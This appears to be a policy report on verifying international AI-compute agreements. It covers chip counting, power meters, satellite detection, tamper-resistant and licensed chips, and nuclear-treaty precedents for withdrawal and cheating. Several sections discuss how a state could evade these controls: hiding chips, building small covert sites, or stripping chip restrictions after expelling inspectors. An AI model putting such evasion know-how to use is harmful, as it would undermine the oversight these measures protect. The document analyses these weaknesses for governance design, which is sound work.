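*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searching for hidden buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later chips might also report their rough location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers at known places. Because so few companies supply the chips, inspectors could also count them at the factory. If a state had received 100,000 chips and could show inspectors only 90,000, the other parties would know that 10,000 were missing, but not where they were or how they were being used.

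Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each largely independent of the others. One consists of security features inside the chips that log their work. Two use equipment attached from outside: taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, namely whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. A state that cheated at a declared data centre would have to get past all six, but several of them would show little or nothing about a secret site:

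| Method | At a declared data centre | At a secret state site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Shows whether the declared chips are still there | Shows that chips are missing, but not where they went | Inspectors could start counting now |
| Features in chips, taps and sensors | Show whether the chips did the declared work | Show nothing, unless the hidden chips also have them | Mostly need years of development |
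| Inspections | Confirm what the state has declared | Can confirm a suspicion, if the state opens the site | Possible now |
| Intelligence agencies | Provide an independent check | May find the site and who runs it | Already at work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | May expose a false declaration | May reveal the site and its purpose | Need little preparation |

Baker and colleagues can't say how well the methods that rely on people would work, because this depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government that chose its staff carefully might hide a small project for a long time.

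There is now better evidence that secret training can be detected at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to recognise training from power use if a state was trying to disguise it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden among ordinary work for customers, and that during a long training run a statistical test catches most cases within a day. In the earlier example, an American data centre with 20,000 H100 chips secretly trained a model while claiming to serve chatbots. In one day those chips would perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, only 7 per cent of the 10²⁵ ceiling. The result applies to training in which the chips work in step, and detection depends on the state leaving the meter in place.

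*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a further check on declared sites. Devices on the cables would store a short digital fingerprint of everything that entered or left the data centre, and an auditor could later demand the original data and compare it with the fingerprint. This is meant to stop operators from secretly removing the results of undeclared work.

Such equipment still has to be built and tested against determined attackers. A University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Hidden sites need different methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and groups those for covert projects separately.

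### How small a hidden site could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and gives off as much heat, so it needs large cooling equipment. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. There are also few large data centres to check. One estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them.

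Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on a single analysis of public data, in which a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the smaller ones. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents. It does not rule out detection below that level, and intelligence agencies may well have better methods.

The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state actively concealed one, Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A government that cheats will surely try to hide its site, so the figure of 10,000 is probably too optimistic for a state-backed project, at least with public methods.

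Chip records also limit what a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million could be traced to the company that owned them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is far too many for an agreement concerned with sites of 10,000 chips. Even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China, about 11,000 would still be missing, enough for one such site.

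The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how many chips a determined search would find. In Plan A, a scenario it published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to control AI. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group thinks the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. By Epoch's count, the other 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips of average power today. These estimates are judgements, and they don't count the chance of finding the project later. But they suggest that a major state could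 probably hide enough chips for the site in the example below if it prepared before signing.

### The time from the first operation to a response

Suppose a Chinese ministry installs 10,000 H100-equivalents in a secret building, and each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the rate used earlier. The site would pass the limit in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about three days, the 10²⁵ ceiling in 29 days, and 10²⁶ in about 290 days.

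The other parties would have to notice the building, establish who ran it and what it was for, and then respond. If they took one month to notice it, two to attribute it, and three to agree on a response and carry it out, the site would have performed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then. That would be much too late to enforce either limit. But it would be almost four months before a run of 10²⁶ FLOP finished, which would be soon enough if that was the size of run everyone feared.

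A low ceiling is useful even if inspectors can't catch a violation before a run passes it, because the distance between the ceiling and the first really dangerous training run gives the other parties time to respond. MIRI's limit leaves more time than a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it also prohibits much more training that may be harmless.

A larger secret site would leave far less time. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the ministry could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. On the assumptions above, the others would not have noticed the site by then. But the ministry would probably have to build a new site to hold so many chips. Construction would take about four months even at the fastest pace in Finke's figures, and satellites might detect it.

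The speed of detection matters as much as its certainty. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article on lessons from arms control, asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful and what else inspectors would learn. A government that could prove its innocence in a week by opening a military data centre might refuse because the inspection would reveal other secrets. Its rivals would then have to rely on slower and less certain intelligence.

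### Why the available time shrinks

Better algorithms would give the other parties less time each year. At the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement starts would soon be within reach of a much smaller site:

| Years after the start | FLOP needed | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 290 days |
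|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 370 |

After one year, the 10,000-chip site would finish in less than the six months a response would take. After two years, the ministry could use a site about a ninth the size of the smallest that satellites reliably detect and still finish in 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as smaller amounts of compute become dangerous.

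The threefold rate might not continue under an agreement. If the treaty restricted research on algorithms, or companies kept their discoveries secret, a small covert team would have to make most of the improvements itself. Aarne and Petrie also argue that algorithmic progress matters less than it seems, because states with more compute can use the same improvements to train better models and build defences against weaker ones. This argument is weaker under a fixed ceiling, since complying states have promised not to use their extra compute that way.

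Even without better algorithms, a state that complies can build up chips for a later breakout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, installed compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. If the follower broke the pause at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have many more chips.

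Gan calculates how long the pause would benefit both countries by more than they would have to spend on monitoring to deter cheating. In his main example, the pause could last almost 19 months, after which the countries would have less than the 6.9 months they need to respond to a secret advance. Halving the cost of monitoring could extend the pause to almost 32 months, while at double the cost the two countries would never start. Plan A's pause lasts five years, so on these numbers it would need much cheaper monitoring or some other improvement.

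The dates are only illustrative, because Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumes others. The follower in his model also advances at full speed, which looks more like cheating across the country's main data centres than at one small hidden site. But the mechanism is plausible, and a ceiling on training runs alone would not slow it. A limit on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would help.

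### Chips that report and chips that restrict

Aarne and Petrie's tamper-resistant chips are based on the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explain how this could enforce a ceiling. The second processor would count the operations behind each intermediate result and attach the count to it. Adding up the counts for a finished model would give the total FLOP used to train it, without the owner having to show anyone the model or its data.

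Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which the chips only verify compliance from those in which they also enforce it. If the chips only verify, their owner can run anything on them but can prove to other states what it has run. A state that stopped providing this proof could expect the others to retaliate, probably by abandoning the ceiling themselves. If the chips also enforce the ceiling, they block any training run that would exceed it, even against their owner's wishes.

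The chips would need updates as the rules changed, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that all the major parties approve each update with their own cryptographic keys. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules indefinitely. If the parties couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the existing ones. A Chinese government that left the treaty couldn't use an update to lift the limit on its chips, because it would lack the American key.

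Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than agreements enforced by the chips themselves. If China stopped providing proof of compliance, the United States could immediately start training above the ceiling. If the chips enforced the rules, China might secretly find a way around the restrictions and gain a lead while American engineers were still trying to unlock their own chips. China could also refuse to approve the update that would unlock the American chips.

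A simple version of their model shows why the delay matters. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power and losing it at nothing. If defecting first gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning, defection is worth 1.125 times the present balance, so it should comply only if it thinks the chance of a race ending in catastrophe is above about 11 per cent. If its chance of winning rose to 90 per cent because the other side's chips were locked, that threshold would rise to about 26 per cent.

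If even a very short breach could give the cheater a decisive advantage, a warning would come too late, and chips that prevent breaches would be better than chips that only report them. Aarne and Petrie think such a quick advantage is not currently plausible, because with nearly continuous verification the cheater might have only hours to gain it. Neither kind of chip would help against a hidden site that used older chips without these features.

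### Who should hold the keys

A simpler way to restrict chips is to license them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe licences that let a chip perform a fixed number of operations before it needs a new licence. Suppose each licence covers 10²¹ FLOP, about 29 days of work for one chip. If the authority stopped renewing licences for a site with 10,000 chips, the site could perform at most another 10²⁵ FLOP. Weekly licences would lower that limit to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Refusing to renew the licences would also stop everything else the chips were doing, including harmless services for hospitals or banks.

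The effect on a major state depends on whose signature a licence needs. If either an American or a Chinese signature is enough, the arrangement protects both countries from abuse, but each can keep licensing its own chips after breaking the treaty. If a licence needs both signatures, either government can shut down the other's AI industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower version in which several parties must sign before a large training run begins, and calls this "akin to distributing a veto". This version would not affect ordinary services, but the chips would have to distinguish a large training run from other work.

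Aarne and Petrie think a mutual veto could be useful even if nobody expected to use it much, because it would give the lagging country some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare it to the balance of threatened sabotage proposed by Hendrycks and his colleagues, but without the physical destruction. The leading country would be giving its rival a great deal of power over its own economy, which would be a very large concession for the United States.

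*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the main objection to remote switches as political, because many states would refuse to give anyone else that much leverage over them. In 2025, China accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Chinese officials would hardly accept a remote switch designed in America.

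Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could each supply a supervising processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither country would then have to trust the other's processor, although both would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, and would be almost certain to catch one if there were 10,000. A state that needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run would find sampling much harder to evade than one that needed only a few.

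None of this could be ready quickly for every chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that software licences could be available within a year but would offer little resistance to a well-resourced state. They expect the sealed supervising processors to take several years, but Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Even after engineers finished a new chip, the old ones would remain in use for years.

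### When a state expels the inspectors

Suppose China has installed sealed processors in all its declared chips. In the third year it expels the inspectors, removes the power meters and announces that it is leaving the agreement. If the processors only verify compliance, the chips keep working normally, and 100,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month. The United States would at least know immediately that it was free to respond.

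Chips that need American licences should stop working when their current licences expire. But the Chinese government would have the chips in its own buildings and could put its best engineers to work on them. Aarne and Petrie accept that, at least initially, the enclosures could not be considered fully secure against an owner with unrestricted access, so they want random inspections. Licences would therefore be least reliable after China had expelled the inspectors. The licences might still cause a useful delay, because Chinese engineers would have to remove the restriction from thousands of chips before starting a large run.

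Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from a single point. This works when a company has broken its government's rules, but if the government is the violator, someone else would have to control the switch. Their paper does not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen if they found a violation.

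The parties could reduce this problem by keeping some of each state's hardware abroad. Scher and colleagues mention the option of putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A departing state would then lose part of its computing power without anyone having to enter its territory. Neither great power would like this, and each would have to trust the host government to resist pressure from the other. The arrangement also wouldn't affect chips a state had secretly kept at home.

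A state that makes its own chips could also escape the agreement's controls by resuming production of unrestricted chips and gradually replacing the controlled ones. Aarne and Petrie note that this would take time and give other states a chance to react. They add that no state currently has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips on its territory, and that governments could deliberately keep it that way.

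### Which supplies other countries can still withhold

Both powers depend on foreign suppliers, above all TSMC and ASML. TSMC also dominates the packaging that AI chips require, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use.

China is trying to reduce its dependence, with mixed results. In August 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek delayed a new model. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the official reason was trouble making the model work on chips from Huawei, another Chinese company. In November 2026 Bessent still put China many years behind, but the low orders he described for Nvidia's H200 chips suggest that China will accept slower progress now for more independence later.

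American export controls have become broader, but there have always been ways around them. Aarne and Petrie think the October 2023 rules defined the relevant chips well, and that smuggling then replaced legal ways of avoiding the controls. According to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers*, American officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, and resellers in China now check for them. The restrictions of 16 November 2026 extended the controls to computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

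The United States and its allies could respond to a Chinese violation by cutting off China's access to chips, memory, manufacturing equipment and foreign data centres. China already has a large stock of chips, so the cutoff would affect it less in the first weeks than over the following years, as it tried to expand its data centres and replace old chips.

Export controls can also help an agreement last by keeping the follower's stock of chips small. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That gives American officials a reason to keep the controls after signing, even though China would probably demand looser ones.

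Other countries have much less to withhold from the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle stop supplying it, and together they could seriously damage its AI industry. But they depend on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to punish it, and certainly not at China's request. China could restrict rare earth exports, as it did in 2025, but this too would work slowly, because the United States would already have a large stock of chips.

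A treaty could make the pressure more equal by requiring the supplier countries to join and to stop deliveries to whichever power broke the ceiling. China would have good reason to ask for such a clause, because otherwise an embargo would mainly threaten China. But it would also have good reason to doubt that Taiwan or South Korea would ever apply the clause to the United States.

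## What nuclear agreements show about withdrawal and cheating

The United States and Russia have left, suspended or secretly broken several treaties that limited their nuclear forces, and nobody could make either comply. North Korea and Iran, which are far weaker, came under UN sanctions, and Israel and the United States also bombed Iran.

Most of these agreements let a state withdraw over "extraordinary events" after three or six months' notice, a clause that several compute proposals copy. The exception is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which has no such clause.

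### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The thinking was that neither side would strike first if it couldn't shield itself from retaliation. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice in response to extraordinary events. *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, points out that each party could apparently decide for itself whether such events had occurred, and that the treaty had no mechanism for evaluating its decision.

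President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In its note, reprinted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States didn't accuse Russia of any breach. It argued that terrorists and hostile states were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had recently shown they would use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. This argument was only loosely connected to the treaty, which limited missile defences, since the attackers of 11 September had used airliners. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* reports that Senator Joseph Biden didn't think the threats met the treaty's test for withdrawal, but doubted that a legal argument would stop the president.

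The United States had spent most of 2001 trying to persuade Russia to withdraw jointly from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President Vladimir Putin refused but was willing to modify the treaty. In a statement that Russia's UN ambassador circulated in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001), Putin accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal but called the US decision mistaken. He said it didn't threaten Russia, which could already overcome missile defences. Two weeks earlier, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5 to preserve the treaty, with 62 abstentions, but America's allies barely criticised the withdrawal.

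The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002 (Bush, 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear warheads. The Russian parliament's 2000 law ratifying START II had named a US exit from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would let Russia leave START II (quoted in Russian Life, 2000, *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*).

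Linking two treaties in this way could deter a state from leaving one if it valued the other, but START II hardly mattered to the state that was leaving. It had never entered into force, and Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called Russia's step more symbolic than substantive. The two presidents had already signed a replacement in May, with a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, well below the 3,000 to 3,500 in START II (*Brief Chronology of START II*, 2003). But the replacement had no verification of its own, and its limits officially applied for only one day, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out.

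No agreement replaced the limits on missile defence, and the United States later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Russia's main response came in 2018, when Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons and justified them largely by the American exit, according to Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*. Four of them would fall outside both remaining US-Russian missile treaties, Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* noted. Russia might have built such weapons anyway, but its quiet reaction in 2002 gave little indication of the eventual consequences.

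The ABM Treaty had earlier survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach until 1989, then admitted it and dismantled the radar. The United States complained throughout but stayed in the treaty. The case is a rare example of a great power returning to compliance, though it took six years and a Soviet leader who wanted better relations.

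### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles and inspected each other's sites until inspections ended as planned in 2001.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Baker reports that Russia had started developing it about five years earlier. The United States may not have been able to identify the missile as a violation any sooner. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

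Russia at first denied that the missile existed, and later said its range was under 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaching the treaty, claiming that American armed drones counted as cruise missiles, which Baker considers tenuous, and that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty's consultative commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything. In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in making the missile.

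In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. Russia didn't, so in February 2019 the United States both suspended its own obligations as a remedy for the breach and gave six months' notice under the exit clause. Russia immediately announced its own suspension, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. NATO governments supported the American finding, but they had no way to make Russia destroy the missiles.

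The violation may not have been the only reason for the exit. The Trump administration also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range. Some American officials wanted similar missiles in Asia. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

Putin offered not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had none. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the missile in dispute. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium on deploying them.

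Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, because it found the violation before Russia gained a substantial advantage. By his account, five years after the first accusation Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet force before the treaty. But the response to the violation failed, because five years of evidence, talks and minor sanctions didn't persuade Russia to give up the missiles.

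### Russia's suspension of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach for refusing to let inspectors return.

Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. He argued that Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were helping Ukraine against it. The treaty had an exit clause with three months' notice but no clause for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. By contrast, Baker notes that New START's predecessor, START I, let either side suspend almost all monitoring in a crisis while dispersing its nuclear forces to protect them.

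The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors, but both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. This closely resembles the earlier hypothetical in which China shuts out inspectors but promises to respect a compute ceiling. The United States could tolerate the loss of inspections for a while because it could still count missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. But satellite images couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, and the State Department could no longer certify that Russia was within the warhead limit.

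The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer and demanded a new treaty that included China, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China, whose arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, refused to take part. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Russia wanted Britain and France included as well. The treaty between two powers had become harder to renew because a third was catching up, and a compute agreement that left out a growing AI power could face the same problem.

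For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia had agreed in February that talks were needed, but by late September the Kremlin was complaining that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In October Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi at the APEC summit, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO still described a treaty among all the nuclear powers only as a possibility, the Russian agency RIA Novosti reported in *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*.

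### North Korea's disputed exit from the NPT

The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbids the other parties from acquiring any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in those other states. Under Article X, a party that wants to leave must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. The inspectors soon found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the agency's alleged bias. The Security Council asked it to reconsider, and after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice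 on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The freeze held for eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the treaty's three-month notice period in 1993.

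Other governments objected that North Korea couldn't resume a suspended notice ten years later and had to give a new three months' notice. It was also unclear whether a state already in breach could escape the consequences by leaving. The treaty has no rule on who decides such disputes, and its parties have never formally ruled on this one. At their next meeting, the chair put North Korea's nameplate in a drawer to avoid deciding whether the country was still a member. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Security Council demanded in 2006 that North Korea retract its announcement, which is slightly weaker than declaring the withdrawal void.

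The argument made little practical difference. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions, partly because China opposed them. Sanctions came only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. North Korea has since carried out five more tests, and Baker notes that an international network of sensors detected all six. The tests were easy to detect, but by then it was too late to prevent North Korea from building the weapon.

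### How the Iran deal could restore sanctions

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. That level of enrichment is enough for power stations but far short of the 90 per cent typical of weapons. American officials estimated that these limits, together with a cut in the number of centrifuges, would lengthen Iran's breakout time to about a year. In exchange, the Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231.

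The Western governments worried about what would happen if Iran cheated. A new sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked it. Resolution 2231 therefore contained a procedure known as snapback, which required a vote to keep sanctions off instead of a vote to put them back. Any one of the participating states could start it:

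| Time after the complaint | Rule in Resolution 2231 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A participant tells the Council that it believes another has seriously failed to keep the deal | Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint against Iran on 28 August |
| Day 10 | If no member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, as president, put forward a draft |
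| By day 30 | The Council votes on the draft | On 19 September four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained |
| End of day 30 | Unless the Council has adopted the draft, the old sanctions return automatically | The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September |

Under this procedure, a veto could only help restore the sanctions. Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed the draft resolution to keep them lifted, even if the other 14 members had supported it. In 2025 no veto was needed, because the draft received only four of the nine votes it required. The complaining states also didn't have to prove the breach to the Council. Russia and China had accepted these terms in 2015 knowing that the procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

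On 8 May 2018 Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. The deal was a political commitment and not a treaty, so the United States did not have to give notice before leaving. It brought back its own sanctions and threatened to penalise foreign companies that traded with Iran. European governments opposed the decision and set up a payment channel to protect trade, but most large companies left Iran anyway.

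Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in steps. It cited a passage in the deal that allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the 15 Security Council members disagreed because the United States had left the deal, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the UN sanctions restored, but nearly everyone else ignored the declaration.

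On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. When the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Iran then stopped cooperating with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of the uranium.

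Britain, France and Germany then used snapback partly as leverage. They offered to postpone it for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides didn't reach an agreement in time. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but it also won only four votes.

Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions as legally void. They argued that the European governments had no right to complain of Iran's breaches because they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits. They also said the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, to which the Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. The argument that the United States had broken the deal first carries some political weight, but Resolution 2231 didn't require the complaining state to have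 complied with the deal itself. The resolution's process for restoring sanctions prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes in the Security Council, but it couldn't make them enforce the sanctions. UN sanctions depend on governments to apply them, and these two were among Iran's most important partners.

Iran was still in the NPT in late November 2026, but its politicians were openly discussing an exit. On 28 March, during a new round of American and Israeli strikes, a lawmaker announced a fast-track bill to leave, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill's supporters cited the treaty's extraordinary-events clause. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported that a spokesman for parliament's national security committee said the treaty had not protected Iran from attack and that the policy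 of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged.

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. Lawmakers then submitted another bill to withdraw from the NPT, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* in Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah. On 15 November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand" in Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). A week later the head of the security committee said parliament could pass the law urgently once the country's leaders had decided, according to *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* on the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. Those leaders may find threatening to leave more useful than leaving, because the three-month notice period would give Iran's enemies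 a warning and a reason to strike.

### Why some states paid more than others

When the United States or Russia left or broke a treaty, the other mostly responded by freeing itself from the same limits. The United States faced almost no consequences for leaving the ABM Treaty with proper notice, and not many more for leaving the Iran deal without notice. It was even able to hurt companies from the countries that stayed in the Iran deal. Russia kept the missile at issue in the INF Treaty dispute even though the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies over it.

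Iran suffered far more for breaches that began after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal than the United States did for leaving. Size alone doesn't explain this, because North Korea is smaller and poorer than Iran and built nuclear weapons without being bombed. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and China was willing to shield it in the Security Council at the decisive moment. The states that escaped force were those that could do enough damage in retaliation or had a powerful protector. Iranian politicians can see this, which makes it harder to persuade them that staying in the NPT keeps Iran safe.

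In a compute agreement, the United States and China should therefore expect each other to respond to a breach mainly by resuming development. Sanctions might restrain some of the other 40 parties in the imagined agreement, but those parties could reasonably complain that the rules bound only them. There is little evidence in the nuclear record that a treaty body could order either the United States or China to surrender its chips.

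These cases may also make nuclear agreements look less successful than they were, because agreements attract attention when they fail. Baker finds that neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation possible, keeping far more long-range weapons than a ratified treaty allowed. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of weapons from Europe for decades. Neither superpower could force the other to comply, but both found compliance worthwhile for long periods.

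### Where the comparison with compute holds

Baker sees several similarities between verifying nuclear treaties and verifying limits on AI training. In both cases, the equipment has legitimate uses, companies as well as governments own it, and inspectors must work close to valuable secrets. Inspectors can also keep an inventory of uranium, and they could keep one of chips.

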